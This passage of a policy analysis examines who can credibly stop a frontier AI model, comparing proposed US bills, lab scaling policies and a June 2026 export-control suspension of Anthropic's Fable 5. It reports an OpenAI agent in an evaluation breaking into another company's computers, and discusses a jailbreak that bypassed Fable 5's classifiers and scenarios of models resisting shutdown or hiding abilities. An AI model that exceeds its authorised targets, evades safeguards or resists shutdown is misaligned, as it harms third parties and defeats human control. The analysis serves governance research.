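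But the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Red-teaming is structured testing in a controlled environment, so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that "other structured testing" includes tests in an uncontrolled environment.

The government has the better argument. An intrusion into another company's computers happens outside the test, whatever instructions the agent was following. The exemption exists so that developers can provoke bad behaviour where it can do no harm, and that reason no longer applies once the behaviour affects third parties. A court might well agree, but the bill's wording does not guarantee it.

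Even without the exemption, the break-in would not clearly meet the bill's criteria. Reports mention no deaths, no damage near $100 million and no shutdown instruction that the agent resisted, so the remaining grounds are concealment and loss of control. OpenAI said the evaluation "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", so an agent that hacked the wrong target was arguably pursuing an intended goal by unintended means. The government could reply that the agent got past a safety restriction without permission, which resembles one of the bill's examples of loss of control.

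Legislators could fix the exemption by adding one sentence that ends it as soon as a system acts on a computer the tester has no permission to attack. A court could check that from server logs. But legislators would know to add the sentence only because they had already seen the case.

### A danger with no incident

The dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 fits the bill's list even less well. Amazon researchers had found a bypass that let the model identify software vulnerabilities and demonstrate how to exploit them. The bypass alarmed officials in June, and the Commerce Department responded with export controls on Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5.

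A model that finds vulnerabilities at a user's request is not resisting a shutdown or concealing anything from its monitors. Officials could argue that someone had altered a safety restriction without permission, but the bill's example covers only alterations made by the technology itself. Officials worried most about what people might do with the model next, while the bill requires an incident that has already happened. Lieu's office complained that Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law", but officials facing the same facts under Lieu's bill would probably still have needed an export law.

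### The FRONTIER Act's power to stop a model

A second bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), does contain a power to stop a model before anything has gone wrong. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it as H.R. 9925 on the same day as Lieu's bill, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a revision that would let states keep stricter laws, but Broadband Breakfast found that no bill text had followed.

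| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can order a stop | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Ground | One of four kinds of incident | A finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Must something have happened already? | Yes | No |
| Models used only inside a company | Probably outside, but arguable | Covered |
| How long an order lasts | No limit stated | Up to 45 days if provisional, then 90 days at a time |
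| Court review | Available at once, but the order stays in force | Only after a final order, except for constitutional claims |
| Maximum fine for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day, with up to ten years in prison for wilful violations |

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

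*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary published by the Canary Institute, contrasts this threshold with the bill's reporting rules, which would require a developer to report any loss of control within 72 hours even if nobody was harmed. The threshold is high for the size of the possible harm, but the bill gives no figure for its likelihood. The word "imminent" also restricts the threshold less than it seems to, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A Secretary could therefore find a present risk in a model whose worst effects were years away.

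Both events that Lieu's office cited involve the kinds of conduct the bill describes. The OpenAI agent carried out a cyberattack, and Fable 5 could help people find ways to carry one out. The Secretary would still have to judge whether the next attack could injure more than 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property. The bill's definition would not have settled the June disagreement between officials and Anthropic.

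The drafters added procedural safeguards to this open-ended ground. The Secretary must state the basis for an order and the conditions for lifting it, and must lift it once the company meets them. The company can ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary has to show adequate evidence. The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts, and can renew a final order only after a new finding.

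Even so, the Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination alone. If the Secretary lets it lapse without a final order, a company with no constitutional claim never gets to challenge it in court. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $8.3 billion over 45 days, although an order against one model would cost it only part of that.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes these orders as the only way any federal actor may restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The limit also binds the President, but it depends on the government's reasons for acting. Officials who said they were keeping a technology from a foreign rival could still try to use an export law, unless a court found that fear of an imminent catastrophe was a substantial part of their motive.

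The bill does not oblige the Secretary to use the power, even after a warning of imminent catastrophic risk. The largest developers, roughly five companies by the Canary Institute's count, would have to hire licensed outside assessors, who must alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding such a risk. According to the commentary, the bill also gives officials no power to subpoena documents, whereas Lieu's bill does.

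### Thresholds that companies write for themselves

AI companies know their models better than legislators do, so they might write better grounds for stopping a model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, ties safeguards to capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Under the October 2024 version, Anthropic would withdraw a model that had crossed a threshold if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place, and would pause training if necessary.

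The policy had its main test in May 2025, and its written threshold did not settle which safeguards to apply or what they had to cover. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards to its new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. Shortly before, it had narrowed the security standard for that level, which no longer required protecting the model's weights against sophisticated insiders.

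In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the promise to stop regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the world could become less safe. The new version separates the steps Anthropic will take alone from those it recommends for the whole industry. It still provides for delaying development, but in narrower circumstances that depend on Anthropic's lead over its rivals and its own view of the risk.

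OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, distinguishes "High" from "Critical" capability in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The revision dropped persuasion from the list of tracked risks and allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to publicly acknowledge that it was relaxing them and judge that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

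Both companies can amend these documents themselves. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and OpenAI's leadership decides on the advice of its internal safety group, with a board committee overseeing the process. A pause threshold does little to bind a lab that can raise it when a model reaches it, although publishing the threshold makes raising it embarrassing.

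The FRONTIER Act would give the documents some legal force. Developers above a certain size would have to publish a framework, comply with it and hire an independent auditor every year, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. But the bill would not require a framework to include a commitment to pause, and the fines for breaking commitments would give developers a reason to commit to less. A developer would also have 30 days after a major change to its framework to publish a justification, so it could raise a threshold before explaining why, provided that the new framework met the government's minimum requirements.

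### The AGI clause

Microsoft and OpenAI faced a similar drafting problem in a commercial contract. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's board had the right to decide when the company had reached AGI. The board could therefore have cut off Microsoft's access to OpenAI's most valuable technology by declaring that it had.

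The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a financial test that defined AGI as systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. Profits would be easier to audit than "most economically valuable work". But a company might earn little from a very capable system, or a lot from a less capable one.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. They also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI, so that less money depended on the panel's decision. Under a further agreement in April 2026, OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft continue until 2030 regardless of its technological progress.

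The companies could replace a disputed judgment with dates because they were mainly dividing money. But no one can tell from a date whether a model is dangerous. The closest equivalent in a stop rule is an expiry period, like the FRONTIER Act's 90 days, which forces the holder to look at the evidence again but still leaves them to decide what to conclude from it.

### What precision and vagueness cost

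Rules work well for setting the procedure for a stop, including who may order it, which companies must obey, what happens to the weights, how long the order lasts and who has to prove what. They can also name grounds that a court can check after the event, such as deaths or unauthorized access to a computer. But whoever holds the power to stop a model still has to judge how likely a harm is before it happens, how severe the response should be and when it is safe to resume.

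Drafters can cover more cases by using vaguer words, but the holder may then stop models it should leave alone. In the worked example, assuming the lab tests thoroughly under either kind of rule, if a precise list covers only half the dangers detected, the holder cannot stop the model in the other half of cases. The average loss from those cases is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 80 = 3.6 per run.

A vague power covers all the dangers. But suppose its holder also stops a fraction *f* of safe models, each worth 20 to the lab. The loss from these mistakes is 0.9 × *f* × 20 = 18*f*, so the vague power is better only if *f* is below 0.2, or one safe model in five. If the list covered nine-tenths of the dangers, the limit would fall to one in 25. Both limits would be lower if customers also lost something when a safe model was stopped.

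The calculation leaves out the effect on testing. Vague grounds give a lab that expects no compensation a reason to test for fewer problems, because almost any worrying result could justify an order to stop its model. With precise grounds, the lab knows which findings could lead to an order and can study everything else freely.

Vague grounds also weaken judicial review. Under the FRONTIER Act, a judge could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, and few orders would fail that test when the ground is a "foreseeable" risk. Vague grounds also protect a Secretary who does nothing. The power to act under Lieu's bill is clear after ten deaths, but a Secretary reluctant to confront a lab can always say that a risk is not yet "impending".

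## What makes a holder's power to stop a model credible?

A holder's power to stop a model is credible if people can expect the holder to use it when a model is dangerous enough, and only then. A legal right to give the order does not guarantee this. The holder also has to pass five tests:

- Information: does the holder learn of the danger in time to act?
- Ability: can people carry out the holder's order?
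- Willingness: will the holder bear the cost when the moment comes?
- Restraint: will the holder refrain from using the power for other ends?
- Endurance: does the holder still have the power after using it?

A holder that fails any of the first three tests leaves a dangerous model running. If it has an 80% chance of passing each one in an emergency, and the chances are independent, it will stop the model only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). A holder without restraint stops safe models, or threatens to. A holder without endurance may stop one dangerous model and have no power left to stop the next.

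### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a boss and a subordinate must choose one of several projects that look alike. At least one would be disastrous, so neither wants to choose blindly. Each can put effort into learning what the projects are worth.

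1. If the boss finds out, the boss picks the project that suits the boss best.
2. If only the subordinate finds out, the subordinate recommends a project. The boss accepts it as long as their interests overlap enough to make it better than doing nothing.
3. If neither finds out, they do nothing.

When only the subordinate knows the facts, the boss keeps formal authority but the subordinate has real authority. A government, board or trust that relies on a lab's reports is in the same position as the boss, and may do no more than approve what the lab has chosen. Its position is somewhat worse than the boss's because a frontier model already in use keeps running if the lab reports nothing, so the lab can get its way by staying silent. In the economic model of bosses and subordinates, nothing happens if the boss hears nothing.

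In Aghion and Tirole's model, closer supervision leads subordinates to put less effort into learning the facts, because a boss who checks everything rarely lets them choose. Supervision doesn't reduce effort in the worked example under uncompensated government control, because the lab makes no extra effort to begin with. If officials in that case cannot see the lab's test results, an inspector who independently found half of the dangerous models would cut the average loss per run from 8 to 4, before wages.

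Aghion and Tirole found that urgency gives subordinates more real authority, since the boss has less time to check what they say. An emergency is therefore when a holder depends most on the lab's account.

Outsiders can supply some of the missing information. Hugging Face discovered the July break-in on its own systems before OpenAI took responsibility. In June, the government learned of the bypass in Fable 5 from Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors (Masnick, 2026). But Amazon's researchers could examine Fable 5 because Anthropic had released it, and Hugging Face noticed the intrusion after it had happened. Neither route would reveal a danger in a model that a lab was still running quietly for its own staff.

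Evaluators embedded in the lab might help make an outside holder's power to stop a model credible, but only if they could report to that holder without asking the lab's permission. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's share-offering documents to mean that the company accepts embedded evaluators even if its rivals do not have them.

The holder also has to recognise a warning. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed definitions of "loss of control" and found that they differed on basic points, such as whether people could ever regain control. They proposed ranking events by severity (how many people are affected and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). Persistence is especially useful for timing a stop, because the holder can wait for better evidence if the harm will be easy to interrupt later, but may have to act on a suspicion if it won't. Stix and colleagues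 also warned that without an agreed definition, people may raise false alarms over minor events and miss the early signs of serious ones.

### How high must the risk be before a holder acts?

Suppose the holder knows about the danger and can stop the model. Let *p* be the chance that the model will cause a disaster if it keeps running, *D* the total harm from the disaster, *s* the share of that harm the holder would bear, and *C* the cost of the stop to the holder. A holder who considers only its own losses stops the model when

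*p × s × D > C*

At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate of about $185 million a day, 18 days without revenue would cost the company $3.3 billion. A holder that faces this cost and would bear 1% of the harm from a $1 trillion disaster has $10 billion to lose from the disaster, so it would stop the model only if the chance of disaster were above 33%. A holder that faces the same cost but would bear all of the harm would stop the model at any chance above 0.33%.

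The first holder's inaction could be very expensive for everyone else. This holder leaves the model running at a 10% chance of disaster, even though the expected harm is $100 billion, or 30 times the cost of stopping it.

A holder that bears all the harm may still decide badly, because a stop also costs other people money. Suppose the 18 days would cost the model's users a further $6.7 billion, for a total of $10 billion. The right threshold, counting everyone's losses, is then 1%. A holder applies this threshold if its share of the total cost equals its share of the harm. If it bears all of the harm and none of the cost, it has reason to stop the model even when harm is very unlikely.

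| Harm the holder would bear | Cost of the stop to the holder | The holder stops if the chance of disaster is above |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion (1%) | $3.3 billion | 33% |
| $131 billion (13%) | $3.3 billion | 2.5% |
| $1 trillion (all) | $3.3 billion | 0.33% |
| $1 trillion (all) | $10 billion, including users' losses | 1% |
| $1 trillion (all) | Nothing | 0% |

The $131 billion in the table is Mowshowitz's figure for the money Anthropic had on hand before its share sale. If courts could take all of it after a disaster, and the company counted no other losses, its threshold would be 2.5%. If the harm were $10 trillion, the right threshold would fall to 0.1%, but the company's would stay at 2.5% because it could still lose only $131 billion.

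These figures rest on several simplifications. The stop would cost Anthropic less if customers switched to another of its models, and more if they left for good. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers can leave at any time.

The formula also assumes that stopping the model removes the whole risk. Suppose a rival might release something just as dangerous, so stopping only halves the chance of disaster. The holder who bears 1% of the harm then waits until the chance of disaster without a stop is above 67%. Labs take the risk from rivals seriously. Mowshowitz, for example, reads Anthropic as unwilling to slow its development alone and wanting any slowdown to cover the industry.

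A lab that pauses training may fall behind its rivals as well as lose some sales. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and notes that the company claims it will lose to rivals if it fails. A board that believes this claim might expect a long pause to cost the company most of its value.

Nobody can measure *p* precisely, and two honest people looking at the same tests may disagree about it by a factor of ten. The formula also leaves out risk aversion, and a holder who feared ruin would stop sooner. The people who make the decision also have their own incentives. An official may worry about blame and a director about dismissal, and neither will personally bear a fixed share of $1 trillion.

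### Why a sincere promise to stop may fail

A plan is time-inconsistent if someone would choose it today but will not want to carry it out later, even though their aims have not changed. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the example of a government that wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain. It could announce that it will never build dams to protect houses there. But once the houses are there, protecting them is better than letting them flood. People foresee this, so they build the houses, and the government builds the dams.

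Customers' expectations may make a holder's power to stop a frontier model less credible. If a hospital expects that nobody will switch off a model that hospitals rely on, it has little reason to pay for a backup. When many hospitals go without one, a stop becomes so harmful that the holder will avoid it, as the hospitals expected.

A lab's growth has a similar effect. Suppose a lab has a tenth of Anthropic's revenue, so an 18-day stop costs it $333 million. Suppose also that it would bear $10 billion of the harm from a disaster. Its threshold is then 3.3%, and its directors can sincerely promise to stop any model with a 10% chance of causing one. If revenue grows tenfold, the threshold rises to 33%. The directors may care about the danger as much as before, but keeping the promise would now cost the lab $3.3 billion to avoid an expected loss of $1 billion.

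Time inconsistency also undermines the compensation scheme in the worked example. The lab will test thoroughly if it believes the government will pay it 27 for each stop. But once the tests have found a danger, the government can stop the model without paying. Kydland and Prescott noted the same problem with patents. A government offers patents to encourage invention, but once an invention exists, the government could benefit consumers by withdrawing the protection. A lab would therefore want the compensation written into a statute or contract that a court could enforce.

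Kydland and Prescott's remedy was to bind the policymaker with rules. The grounds for stopping a model are hard to list in advance, but some useful rules don't require a definition of danger. In their flood plain example, a ban on building houses there would work better than a promise not to build dams to protect them. The equivalent for AI would be to require hospitals and power companies to keep a fallback for any model they depend on. An inspector could check compliance, and a stop would do less harm because the fallbacks would already be in place.

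Automatic stops also make the power more credible, because nobody has to decide to act in the middle of a crisis. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposed "circuit-breakers" for accidents such as AI agents interacting too fast for people to supervise, and compared them to the trading halts on stock markets. Circuit-breakers need a trigger that a machine can measure, such as the fall in price that halts trading. There is no trigger that simple when engineers only suspect that a model is hiding its abilities.

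### Can anyone carry out the order?

How easily people can stop a model depends on where its weights are and who is running them.

| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | Main difficulty for an outside holder |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own computers | The company's staff | The staff have to obey |
| Cloud hosts' computers | The company's staff, or each host for its own machines | Every copy has to stop, including any abroad |
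| Inside the company only | The company's staff | Outsiders may not know that the model exists or is still running |
| Wherever people have downloaded published weights | Each person running a copy | Nobody can recall the copies |

When a company serves a model only from its own computers, a single instruction to its staff can end public access. The holder can easily check that public access has ended, because customers notice immediately, but it is harder to check that no copy is still running for the company's researchers.

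When a company runs its model on cloud hosts' machines, the holder can order the company to stop using them or order the hosts to cut the company off. An order to the hosts works even if the company refuses to comply, but the holder has to reach every host. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's analysis of Anthropic's filings, lists Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX among Anthropic's suppliers.

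An order to stop a model used only inside a company depends almost entirely on the company's cooperation. No customer would notice if the model kept running, and a researcher could continue using it under another name. To check compliance, an inspector would need access to the company's computing records and enough knowledge to tell one large job from another.

Once a model's weights are published, no one can fully shut it down. The developer can remove the files from its website, and a government can forbid companies to offer the model, but people who have already downloaded it can still run it on their own machines. The last real chance to stop such a model is therefore before its weights are published. The shutdown controls envisaged in the AI Kill Switch Act would not change that, because users could remove them.

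A model that resisted being switched off would be harder to stop than any in the table. Gruetzemacher's plan for such a case begins with containment, which means cutting the system off from the data centres, networks and power it needs. People would then have to find and remove what was left of it before restoring those services, because dormant copies on scattered devices might otherwise start running again. The most extreme measures could themselves do enormous damage, for instance by cutting power to patients on life support.

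Gruetzemacher argued that leaders are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know that the side effects will be manageable. Backup power and stocks of food and medicine, though unrelated to AI, would therefore make a shutdown order more credible.

Ordinary shutdowns also hurt people who have built their work around a model. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quotes a customer of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, who had just spent time and money moving a project to the model Grok 4.1 Fast when xAI announced that it would retire the model in less than two weeks. The customer swore never to depend on xAI's products again. That was a routine commercial decision about a few older models, with notice. A holder that stopped a leading model in an emergency would give less notice to many more people, and would have to expect some of them to complain to legislators, the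 press or the board.

Retraining depends on the lab's own engineers. Officials can order them to start, but can't tell from outside whether they are doing it well. If the engineers think the order is foolish, they may work slowly or resign, and a replacement team would first have to learn how the original team built the model. An outside holder who cannot count on those engineers can, in practice, only switch the model off.

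### The supplier who said it could take its computers back

Elon Musk has publicly claimed the power to stop a lab from using computers, which is a good test of restraint. In May 2026, Anthropic rented the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis from SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February and develops Grok, a rival to Anthropic's models. *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a "kill-switch clause" in the deal that would let SpaceX take back the computers if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity.

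Musk made the claim in a post on X, which Willison reproduced. Musk wrote that SpaceX reserved this right in case Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Roytburg noted that the press release had no such clause and that it was unclear whether the contract did.

One party has publicly asserted the reclaim right, but nobody has yet shown that it is a term of the contract, and later filings do not settle the matter. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the exit terms that each company described to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Those terms let either side cancel on 90 days' notice and do not mention harm. Under the amended terms in Anthropic's October filing, neither side can give notice until January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other. SpaceX did not file the agreements themselves, and argued that the rules did not require it to.

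Musk did not say in his post what would count as harm or who would judge it. Willison presumed that Musk would decide. Anthropic could presumably challenge the decision in court, but by then it might already have lost the machines.

Unless the contract lets SpaceX withdraw the computers immediately, its power is too slow for an emergency, because the earliest it could recover any of them by giving notice is about the beginning of April 2027. Even with that right, SpaceX could not stop Claude, because Anthropic has other suppliers. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. It made that estimate when the deal was worth $1.25 billion a month, and Anthropic now expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity.

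SpaceX would also lose money by stopping Anthropic's models. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. But SpaceX told the regulator in June that, given the shortage, it could easily redeploy the computers to other customers, or use them for its own models. If that is still true, a stop would cost SpaceX little, so it would be more willing to act on a real danger but would also have less reason to hold back when there was none.

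The investor Chamath Palihapitiya suggested that SpaceX could use its exit right for profit, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). If computing became scarce, SpaceX could cancel the deal and offer Anthropic a new one at two or three times the price, which economists would call hold-up. At the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay an extra $3.1 billion to $6.2 billion every month. Musk replied that SpaceX also faces a risk, since its income would fall if computing became cheap.

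Musk's answer is reasonable about prices. But a supplier with an undefined right to act against "harm" could also demand more rent or try to weaken a competitor while claiming to act out of concern for humanity, and Anthropic would struggle to prove otherwise. Gene Munster, an investment manager whom Roytburg interviewed, was less worried about the provision than about Musk being in charge of it, because Musk can change his mind.

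A holder who lacks restraint also tends to lose information, because a lab that expects such treatment will tell its supplier less. Musk said he agreed to the lease after spending a lot of time with senior Anthropic staff to learn how they try to make Claude good for humanity. Those staff would have reason to be less open if admitting a fault could mean losing the data centre.

### What a stop does to the holder's power

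A holder can lose its power by using it. Shareholders or trustees can replace directors, legislators can repeal a statute, and a court can interpret it more narrowly. A supplier that took back its machines would lose its leverage over the lab once the lab moved elsewhere, and its other customers might leave too. SpaceX has similar exit terms with Google and Reflection AI, another developer, and both would notice how it treated Anthropic.

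A holder who foresees that it could lose its power by stopping a model will wait for a higher risk. Suppose the holder has a 50% chance of losing the power if it stops a model, and values its ability to make future stops at $4 billion. The expected loss of $2 billion raises the cost of the 18-day stop from $3.3 billion to $5.3 billion. For the holder bearing $10 billion of the harm, the risk needed to justify the stop then rises from 33% to 53%.

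A correct decision to stop a model may look like a mistake afterwards, because people see the losses it caused but not the disaster it prevented. In the earlier example, a holder who bears all the harm is right by its own calculation to stop a model with a 0.33% chance of disaster. But it would have to stop about 300 such models to prevent one disaster, and the rest would have done no harm. Few officials or directors would keep their jobs after stopping a dozen models that seemed harmless.

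Evidence gathered after a stop can help the holder defend its decision. If the company keeps the weights, investigators can run the model in isolation to find out whether the fault was real. For example, they can show that the model would have helped an attacker, even if no attack took place. But they cannot confirm that an estimated risk of 0.33% was accurate, so the holder still needs people to accept in advance that most stops at such low odds will turn out to have been unnecessary.

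## What happened when the US government took two models offline in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest and most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) described the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The government lifted the controls 18 days later, after Anthropic strengthened a filter and promised to work more closely with officials.

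The order only paused use of the models. Anthropic did not have to halt training, retrain a model or delete anything. It kept the weights and continued to sell its other models, and its American staff could lawfully keep using the two models internally.

### The rules when Anthropic released the models

President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models ten days earlier, on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the framework covered. Trump also said in the order that he did not intend to authorise "a mandatory governmental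 licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Days before the Commerce order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding rules in an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposed that qualified outsiders test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests showed unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Amodei compared this to aircraft regulation. He wanted to limit the power to those four risks and add safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". His essay leaves officials to judge which risks are unacceptable, so the rules he proposed would still not settle much of the decision in advance.

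Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, almost two months before the voluntary framework's deadline. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that nobody had objected.

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that use it to defend software against attack. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and block those that look like hacking. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous.

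The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped Anthropic attack these safeguards for thousands of hours before the release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that opens up a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic had warned at launch that people would probably find narrower ones.

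### From Amazon's report to the Commerce letter

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that on the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told administration officials its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written attack code for one. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

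Accounts differ on why Amazon took this to the government despite its stake in Anthropic. *The Once and Future Fable*, a commentary published during the suspension, cites an anonymous source who said the White House had asked Amazon to test the model. It also cites a Financial Times report that Amazon's chief executive had discussed only broader concerns about AI.

An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said instead that the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. In both accounts, Anthropic left the models running.

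The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) quotes a copy seen by Bloomberg News. The letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. By about 10 pm that day, users had lost access to Fable 5.

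Although the licence requirement applied only to foreigners, officials probably wanted the models off the market altogether, since they had asked for that earlier in the day. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that officials used export law knowing that Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the models from everyone.

### How serious was the flaw?

David Sacks, a co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's side the next day in a post on X, which Tom's Hardware summarised in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He said officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the government "reluctantly"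 imposed the controls after Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that let someone operate a cyberweapon was serious by any definition, and pointed out that Anthropic had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. He denied any link to Anthropic's earlier quarrels with the administration.

Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow. In its statement on 12 June, it said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It also said it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order, and found the vulnerabilities in it minor and already known. Anthropic later ran the same tasks on weaker models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an attack.

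Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's findings and concluded that the prompts supported defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Security teams often write similar demonstrations to understand a weakness before fixing it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

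The tests on weaker models are strong evidence that Amazon's demonstration gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence that the safeguards were sound, because a technique Amazon tried on an easy task might also have worked on a hard one. *The Once and Future Fable* considers this objection and compares it to worrying about a bear that has left its cage but has so far eaten only flowers.

The commentary also proposes an experiment to settle the matter. Researchers would take real software with an unrepaired flaw that Mythos can exploit and weaker models can't. Someone who didn't know where the flaw was would try to exploit it using Fable 5 and Amazon's technique. If that person did no better than people using the weaker models, that would show the bypass had not released the abilities officials feared. Anthropic said the technique exposed no hacking abilities unique to Mythos, but did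 not describe such an experiment.

Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, had examined both the original and later safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic did not say when CAISI tested the original safeguards, so it is unclear whether Lutnick acted on 12 June despite a favourable assessment from his own department or without waiting for one.

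Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, traced the dispute to two possible standards. Under the first, a government could restrict a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools. Anthropic's defence relied on this standard. Under the second, a government could restrict any model with a sufficiently dangerous capability, even if others have it too. Hoefer thought critics dismissed the second standard too easily, because nobody can recall a capability once it has spread. But nearly every frontier model has some capability that officials could call sensitive.

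An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. This would justify treating Anthropic differently only if Amazon's technique gave users something close to Mythos's abilities, which Anthropic denied. Officials may also have had another reason, as the news site Semafor reported that the White House suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised this when they discussed the bypass.

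### Was access to a hosted model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security tell a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor sales to China, but had never issued one this broad.

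The letter cited two provisions. The regulation 15 C.F.R. 744.22 allows the bureau to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The statute 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

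Neither provision fits the order well. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for using those grounds to restrict every foreign person. Four members of the House asked Lutnick in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process for identifying an emerging technology. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, later testified that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

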